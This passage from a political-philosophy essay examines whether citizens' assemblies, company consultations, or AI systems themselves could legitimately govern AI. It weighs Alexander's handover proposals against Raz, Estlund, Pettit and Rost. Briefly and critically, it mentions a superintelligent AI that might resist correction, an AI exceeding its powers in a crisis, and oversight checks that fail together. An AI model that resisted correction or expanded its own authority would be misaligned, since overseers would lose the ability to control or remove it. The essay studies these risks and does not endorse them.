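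Defenders of assemblies answer that voters already defer to parliaments, whose laws they seldom read. Lafont replies that this deference is not blind, because parties announce their positions beforehand and voters can vote them out afterwards. An assembly could publish its evidence and reasons, or submit its proposals to a referendum. Lafont accepts this because she values assemblies that start a public debate or challenge a government, but she opposes letting an assembly decide for everyone else.

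Irish voters have both accepted and rejected proposals that came from citizens' assemblies. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. But in March 2024 voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that followed a later assembly's recommendations. Voters may not have disagreed with the assembly itself, because the government had altered some of the wording. Even so, the result shows that it would have been unwise to treat the assembly's approval as the public's.

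Lafont's objection is stronger for a global assembly, because no worldwide referendum could check its result. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related criticism that research on AI and democracy concentrates on temporary assemblies and neglects the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. After an assembly disbands, somebody has to keep pressing governments to act on its decisions.

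### The Global Assembly of 2021

The closest precedent for a worldwide body is the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis. Its organisers first picked 100 places by lottery, weighted towards densely populated areas. Local organisations then approached people near each place, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population by age, sex, education and other characteristics. The members met online for 68 hours over eleven weeks from October to December 2021, with interpreters and local hosts to help anyone who lacked the language or the equipment.

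The assembly showed that people with very different lives could discuss a difficult global problem and agree on a text. It presented a first version at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had promised to do anything with it. An evaluation led by the political scientist Nicole Curato (2023) found that the assembly had little influence on the negotiations. It was also small. With a hundred members, each stood for almost 80 million people, and a country of ten million had only about a 12 per cent chance of having a member.

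Some of the organisers wanted to make the assembly permanent. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) reported that a permanent assembly was being set up, with climate as its first subject. They argued that it could bring the public into debates about AI. A newer campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, wants assemblies to contribute to the UN's Global Dialogue. It published recommendations for the next meeting in July 2026, and in September it was still designing materials for community assemblies.

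### What AI companies did with public input

Companies have consulted far more people about AI than any assembly has, though most of their exercises were small until recently. In 2022, according to Landemore, Meta worked with Stanford University and a behavioural research company to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, who discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. Meta held two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI, which produces text and images. Each had more than 1,000 participants. They gave considered opinions on matters such as how open chatbots should be with users, but Meta did not have to follow them.

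In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. The researchers trained an experimental model on the rules that won broad support, and Landemore reports that in some areas it was less biased than the standard one. Anthropic's own products changed much less. In 2024 the company added a principle about disability rights to the rules for Claude, its AI model.

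OpenAI also began seeking public input in 2023, when it funded ten teams from almost 1,000 applicants to test ways of gathering it. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. The same year, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed about 1,000 Americans. In remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang concluded that people wanted OpenAI to be more accountable to its users and did not want it adjusting its models out of sight. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people in several countries with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages that conflicted with those views, so the public influenced the rules, but OpenAI chose which changes to make.

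In the largest recent exercise, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, in one week in 2025, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The Global Assembly had about one 800th as many members, but Anthropic's participants were all existing customers, and they talked to software instead of one another. Landemore complains that a small internal team again wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts but not from the public.

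### Why consultation does not give a company authority

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, explains why such exercises cannot turn a company's rules into public ones. He sees two deficits in the legitimacy of AI systems. The first is opacity, because people cannot follow how a model reaches a decision. A published constitution shows them the general principles but does not explain a particular answer. The second is the lack of a political community. People accept a law partly because it comes from a shared public life in which they can argue and be heard, whereas a company that writes its model's principles asks them to trust it with political choices.

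Consultation does not change that relationship, because the company still chooses the questions and the participants and decides what to do with the answers. The mosquito researchers in Burkina Faso had similar control over how Bana decided, but Bana could refuse the release, while the people Anthropic interviewed could not refuse anything on the public's behalf.

Abiri proposes that citizens draft a constitution for AI through hearings, assemblies and online consultations. The law would then require companies to train every frontier model in the jurisdiction on it, or at least give them strong reasons to. Unlike a survey, this process would have citizens write a rule that companies had to follow. Abiri admits that his argument assumes that training on a constitution works. His argument also creates a difficulty for Landemore and Tang. If authority comes from a particular political community,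 a global assembly has no such community behind it, as Buchanan and Keohane would expect.

A national version could have real power without a new treaty. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, serving for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three constitutions from drafts submitted by AI companies, researchers and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Companies could ignore all three, but would then lose federal contracts that required one of them. The council's influence would come from the government's budget, which American voters indirectly control. The council would have no comparable claim to decide for people in other countries who use the same models.

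### Consent, advice or evidence

The members of a global assembly could consent for themselves but not for the rest of humanity, who would have been left out by a lottery they had not chosen to enter. Governments could authorise the assembly by treaty, promising beforehand to follow its decisions within certain limits, much as the parties to the ozone treaty accepted adjustments to it. The decisions would then bind those states by their own agreement, but their people would be in the same position as the objectors in Bana.

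Without such a treaty, the assembly can only advise. Its advice may still carry more weight than an expert panel's, because it is also evidence of what people would accept once informed. An ordinary poll cannot provide that evidence. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites figures in which 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, but most Americans have probably never had to weigh a pause against a delayed cure or a Chinese lead in AI.

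The evidence would be rough, however. If the world's people would split evenly over a pause once informed, a random assembly of 100 would still give one side at least 55 votes about 37 per cent of the time. With 1,000 members, one side would get at least 55 per cent of the vote in about one assembly in 600. The calculation treats members as independent, but people in a discussion influence one another, so several assemblies that reached the same conclusion separately would be more convincing than a single large one. Even then, the result would support only a claim about hypothetical consent.

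Landemore and Tang's proposal would mainly create a new institution. It would also change the standard for representation if people came to accept a lottery as a substitute for an election. It would not change the concept of consent unless supporters began to describe the assembly's vote as humanity's agreement.

The assembly would also need to be accountable to someone. Its members could not be voted out, and few of them would face any consequence if they judged badly. Publishing their reasons would help, but under Bovens's definition that is only transparency, not accountability. The assembly might work better as a forum that holds others to account than as a decision-maker. Companies would have to explain their plans to it, and a regulator would have to respond to its findings.

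### Whether an assembly could act in time

In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. Scientists waited while a review board of ordinary residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, held months of hearings, as Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts. The board allowed the research with safeguards close to those that scientists had proposed. Observer credits these rules with attracting the biotechnology industry, though having Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nearby must have helped.

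The board was appointed in August 1976 and reported in January 1977, and its safeguards became city law that February. This was soon enough because the universities had suspended the riskier experiments in the meantime. A global assembly on AI would have no such pause, because whether to slow down is the question it would be answering.

The Global Assembly met for eleven weeks, which would just fit inside Amodei's proposed 90-day wait. But raising money, recruiting members and preparing evidence take much longer, so an assembly that had to start from nothing for each new model would always be late. A standing body could respond faster. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* even claims that panels chosen by lot can keep pace with technological change, because they can reconvene quickly. That seems optimistic, since members have jobs and need interpreters.

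The assembly's speed matters less if it keeps to suitable questions. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that citizens are well placed to judge what a society values and how much risk it should bear, but badly placed to diagnose a technical incident. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* counts a little slowness as a merit because it gives people time to reach a decision that others can accept.

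An assembly could therefore meet every year or two to say how much risk is tolerable and what evidence a company should have to provide before going further. A regulator or evaluator would apply those limits to each model. The assembly would then be answering the question about superintelligence that Altman and Brockman left to "society", though governments would still have to enforce its answer. Landemore's plan saves time in another way, by having AI models gather and summarise what people say. Some proposals go further and would let AI systems make the decisions themselves.

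## Giving governing authority to AI systems

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander defended putting AI systems in positions of control on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He distinguished two views that critics tend to confuse. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the earth, even if humans suffer for it. Handoverists put human interests first, but think aligned AI systems in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander rejects the first view and finds the second plausible.

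He starts from a liberal idea of the state as a service provider that supplies coordination, public order and redistribution so that people can pursue their own goals. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, cities would eventually use them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently. He thinks people who insist on a human ruler are relying on something like nationalism, in which the leader has to be one of their own.

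Automating a legislature would hand over the choice of public goals as well as the means of reaching them, because much of a legislature's work is deciding what the public should want. A legislature also compels people who voted against it. By contrast, a city that hires a rubbish contractor decides what it wants from the contractor and can hire another one.

### Five proposals, from weakest to strongest

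Alexander's first proposal, which he calls "Kemalist AI", is to make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself. A would-be tyrant today needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to enforce orders, and either group can refuse. If AI replaced both, whoever commanded the AI soldiers could seize power. Requiring the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve orders together would only let them divide the power among themselves. A majority of voters could instead approve each order with private cryptographic keys, but Alexander doubts that anyone would set this up.

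This is his best argument, because it addresses a danger that exists even if humans keep every public office. But an army loyal to democracy must judge for itself when democracy is under threat. The name presumably refers to Turkey's army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Human soldiers also differ from one another, so some may refuse a bad order, whereas copies of a single AI model would probably all obey or all refuse.

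In the second proposal, "President Claude", a constitutional amendment lets an AI stand for president. Alexander imagines a future version of Anthropic's Claude running against four human politicians in 2028. It cannot lie, it wants nothing for itself, and its policies are closer to the voter's views than any rival's. He asks whether the voter would turn it down for being made of silicon. Most of the difficulty is in knowing whether the candidate is as good as it seems, which he takes as given. But if voters elected it for four years and Congress could remove it, its authority would come from the same source as any other president's.

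The third is a "Parliament of Angels". Each person trains an AI on their political views, and the AI negotiates and votes as that person would if they were better informed and had thousands of hours to spare. The person can overrule it at any time. What people would choose if they knew more is only hypothetical consent. The right to overrule brings it closer to real consent, as long as people hear about each vote in time and can object easily, as the members of Simmons's board could. A company that trained most of the angels could still bias every vote.

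The two strongest proposals listed by Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI* are "Night Watchman" and "God". A night-watchman state is a government that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. In "God", people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

Alexander's ranking of his proposals from weakest to strongest does not match how easily people could reverse them. Voters could replace President Claude at the next election, but Alexander accepts that the AI soldiers in his weakest proposal would be "more final" than human ones. They would have to be more final, because soldiers whose loyalties a president could rewrite would not protect anyone from a coup.

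### What people at the AI companies say

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, opposes handing governing authority to AI systems, but thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. He sums up the AI companies' position as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most of their leaders know that people don't want a handover, but that these leaders have nothing better to offer and talk about democracy in the hope that somebody will work out the details.

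One of Mowshowitz's examples is Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who wants humans to stay in control. Barak would use aligned AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. He also says that people would quickly lose control on the present course. His plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz objects that Barak does not know how to set or enforce one.

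The dispute over handing authority to AI became public on 25 November, when Axios reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees associated with Dario Amodei that humans will and should do so safely. Axios relied on unnamed sources, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, and an Anthropic spokesperson disputed the account. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has rejected the idea of a "silent consensus" for handover.

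Amodei called the claim that he wanted to surrender human free will "absurd" (NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). He wrote that defenders of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions for thousands of years, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He had no such objection in principle to AI driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for praising human agency while selling increasingly capable automation (CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*). Mowshowitz finds the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, but wonders what democratic control would mean in practice.

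Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, has rejected transferring control of society to AI, and OpenAI's leaders have published a statement that people must stay in control. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon was less confident. He wrote that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations keep handing more over to AI because those that do succeed.

Other evidence is weaker. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who regarded rule by a hopefully benevolent AI as unavoidable once superintelligence exists. He did not prefer it, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Parekh estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view. She based the estimate on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, not on a survey. Expecting a handover is also different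 from thinking that anyone has the right to carry one out.

### Raz's case for following a better judge

The best philosophical argument for AI authority comes from Joseph Raz's account of authority, though he was not writing about AI. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he called this account the "service conception" because it holds that authorities exist to serve the people under them by helping them act on reasons they already have. If people would act on those reasons better by following a directive than by using their own judgement, they should let the directive replace that judgement instead of weighing it as one more piece of advice.

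Suppose a hospital has 100 doses of a drug that 300 patients need, and its doctors agree that the doses should save as many lives as possible. The drug saves 40 people if the doctors choose who gets it and 55 if an AI chooses. Given their aim, the doctors should follow the AI, even when they disagree with it. If they replaced 20 of its choices with their own, and chose no better than usual, they would expect to save 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 40 = 52 people, three fewer than if they had kept all of its choices.

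This authority covers only the matters on which the AI does better. If a doctor knows, but the AI doesn't, that a patient will not take the tablets, the doctor should decide that case. The argument is also harder to make to a patient whom the AI denies a dose, since she would clearly do better for herself by ignoring it. On Raz's account, the AI's decision can bind her only through other reasons she has, such as a duty not to take a dose that would probably save someone else.

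The doctors also had to agree on the aim. Suppose the AI could save either 55 older patients, who would live ten more years on average, or 50 younger ones, who would live thirty more. Choosing the older patients would save five more lives, but choosing the younger ones would save 1,500 years of life rather than 550. Better predictions do not settle which matters more. An AI might become better at ethics too, but the doctors could not test whether it had by counting survivors.

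Raz limited legitimate authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. He stated this as a separate condition in a 2006 article, *The Problem of Authority*. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious exception. So is a patient's decision about whether to endure a painful treatment for a few more months of life, even if an AI could predict which choice she would regret less.

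Amodei in effect treats government as another exception, while Alexander treats it more like rubbish collection. Government probably includes both kinds of decision. Few people want to set interest rates themselves, but many would object if an AI took their country to war, however good its reasons. An individual voter in a large country has little say in such decisions, so the value of taking part must lie partly in sharing the decision as an equal. The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases his defence of democracy on this idea, arguing that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise.

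### Knowing better and having the right to rule

A nutritionist may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to make him eat it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund called the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". Someone who is right about what others should do still needs a further reason why they must obey. The objection applies to Raz as well. It would be foolish of the neighbour to ignore advice that would make him healthier, but that doesn't give him a duty to obey it.

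An AI's better results give a hospital's doctors a good reason to use it, but it gains the right to decide only when someone entitled to run the hospital grants it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds a similar distinction in an American court case. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, when sentencing, but could not let it determine the sentence. The court also required warnings about the program's limits.

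An AI system such as Claude could meet Estlund's objection, that knowing better does not entitle anyone to rule, by winning a presidential election. An AI that took power because it knew best could not meet the objection, even if everything it did turned out well, because it would depend entirely on output legitimacy, the legitimacy that comes from good results.

A different objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy. Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, argues that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind and the slave could do nothing about it. Alexander's ideal AI has no wish to abuse its power, but Pettit does not think freedom should depend on a ruler's good wishes. By his standard, people must be able to challenge the AI's decisions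 and force it to change them.

Human institutions also fall short of this standard. Courts and the European Parliament can check the European Commission, but critics whom Rost cites argue that European voters still lack a real political contest over what the Commission does. People might have more control over an AI whose decisions they could appeal than they have over some human officials, provided the appeal could change the result.

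### Whether accountability must end with a human

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that a human must remain answerable for some decisions, which they call the "Non-Delegable Core", however capable AI becomes. They think that being answerable is part of governing, so even excellent decisions by an AI would leave something out if nobody had to answer for them. They also accept that a government can fail the public by refusing to use a system that would help.

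Nobody knows whether being switched off would matter to an AI as dismissal matters to a minister. But removing a bad ruler protects people from further harm whether or not the ruler minds. In this respect, an AI that people could reliably switch off might be easier to deal with than a president who controls the police.

The stronger reason is that accountability is owed to the people who live under the decisions. One AI could audit another, and a third could audit the auditor, but at some point those people, or representatives they can remove, must be able to act on what the auditors find. Humans don't have to make each decision, but they must be able to judge whoever set up the system and change the system if it works badly.

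Making a named person responsible for every AI decision may achieve very little. An official who approves 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She can hardly give her own reasons for a decision, though she can still take the blame for it. In a hospital, it would make more sense to hold the board accountable for adopting the AI, checking its results and keeping it in use.

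### When people cannot follow their ruler's reasoning

Everything so far has assumed that people can tell whether the AI is doing well. Rost asks what happens if they cannot. He argues that existing theories of government take for granted "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those whom they govern. John Rawls wanted governments to give reasons that citizens could follow. Pettit's citizens must be able to recognise arbitrary interference before they can contest it. And people can apply Raz's test only if they can assess the authority's record. (Raz himself said that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, which is close to this but somewhat weaker.)

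In Rost's limited test case, an AI far more capable than any human institution has a single job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew it periodically. Rost assumes the AI honestly tries to do its job. He tests each of six requirements on an existing institution before applying it to this arrangement.

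| Requirement | Existing example | Problem with the superintelligent AI | What Rost thinks would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS in sentencing | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | New theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge its explanations | Technical progress |
| Accepting correction | Roman dictators | It might be able to resist | Technical progress, perhaps |
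| Non-domination | European Commission | People cannot effectively contest its power | New theory |
| Staying within a limited role | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its success leads governments to give it more work | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything that relies on it may fail with it | Better institutions |

He regards four of these failures as structural, meaning that they would remain no matter how well engineers built the AI. These are the two that need new theory and the two that need better institutions.

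His most useful argument is that checks on an AI system may fail together. Legislators, with help from economists, can see whether a central bank meets its inflation target, question its governor, and appoint someone else. If one check is weak, the others may still work. If three independent checks each missed a fifth of serious mistakes, only one mistake in 125 would get past all three. But if every check depends on the same ability to understand the AI, they may all miss the same fifth.

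Other parts of Rost's case are assumptions. He expects a superintelligent AI's reasoning to be incomprehensible because its advantage would come from mental operations that humans cannot perform. But people can often check an answer they could not have found. Even the best computers can fail to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. The doctors don't need to understand how the AI picked its patients to count how many lived. Rost accepts that if the reasoning is only hidden, and better tools could reveal it, the failure of legitimacy is a technical problem after all.

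His conclusion also depends partly on his definition. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the AI well enough for the usual checks to function, so it follows almost automatically that those checks fail under a radical gap. He answers the charge of circularity by pointing out that existing institutions get mixed results on his tests. This shows that his requirements can be met, but not that a real superintelligence would fail them. He also considers only a single AI, and agrees that several different ones checking one another might avoid some of the problems.

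Rost says that the assumption of comparability has gone unexamined because it has always held. Children are a partial exception. Governments make decisions about them that they cannot assess, so the law has adults speak for them. Adults governed by a superintelligence would have no such guardian except another AI.

### Decisions that people can take back

Most of these objections are much weaker when people can reverse the decision to give an AI authority. A health ministry could let the AI allocate the drug for a year, publish the results, hear appeals, and return the job to doctors if more patients died. Estlund's question about who made the AI the boss could then be answered, because a ministry with the authority to allocate the drug delegated the task. Pettit's demand is partly met, since people can contest the system as well as individual decisions. Voters can remove the government that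 adopted it. Rost's worry is smaller because doctors can compare survival rates. The arrangement would be a new institution, but existing ideas of legitimacy and accountability would still apply to it.

But a legal right to take power back is not enough. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus gave up his office after sixteen days in 458 BC, but he lived among people who expected him to and could have made trouble if he had not. Rost describes three ways an AI's role could grow. Legislatures might keep giving it more work because it had done well, it might exceed its powers in a crisis and receive approval afterwards, or the boundaries of its job might be unclear. Each step could be lawful, yet after twenty years people might no longer know how to do the work without the AI. A hospital, for example, could guard against this by having its doctors practise on past cases, which would take some time but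 would not endanger patients.

The objections to giving an AI governing authority apply in full if people cannot take the decision back. An AI's good record over ten years might justify relying on it for an eleventh, but it cannot show that the AI will serve people well in circumstances that nobody has yet imagined. A vote for a permanent handover would also bind the voters' grandchildren, who would not have consented and could never refuse. Constitutions bind later generations too, but those generations can amend them or, at worst, rebel. People also could not hold the AI to account if they had no way to remove it.

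The concept of a right to rule does not require the ruler to be human. Someone who accepted permanent rule by AI because it produced good results would be changing the standard for legitimacy, but not necessarily the concept. However, they could not also claim that everyone living under that rule had consented, unless they redefined consent so that it did not require a chance to refuse.

Alexander would reply that keeping humans in charge may also be irreversible. A dictator with an army of obedient machines might never lose power, and an AI that protected democracy could prevent that. If those were the only two possibilities, the AI might well be the lesser evil. This is an argument from necessity, like Bostrom's, so it needs evidence that the danger is real and that no milder remedy would work. Supporters of the argument would have to rule out Mowshowitz's milder remedy of not building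 superintelligence.
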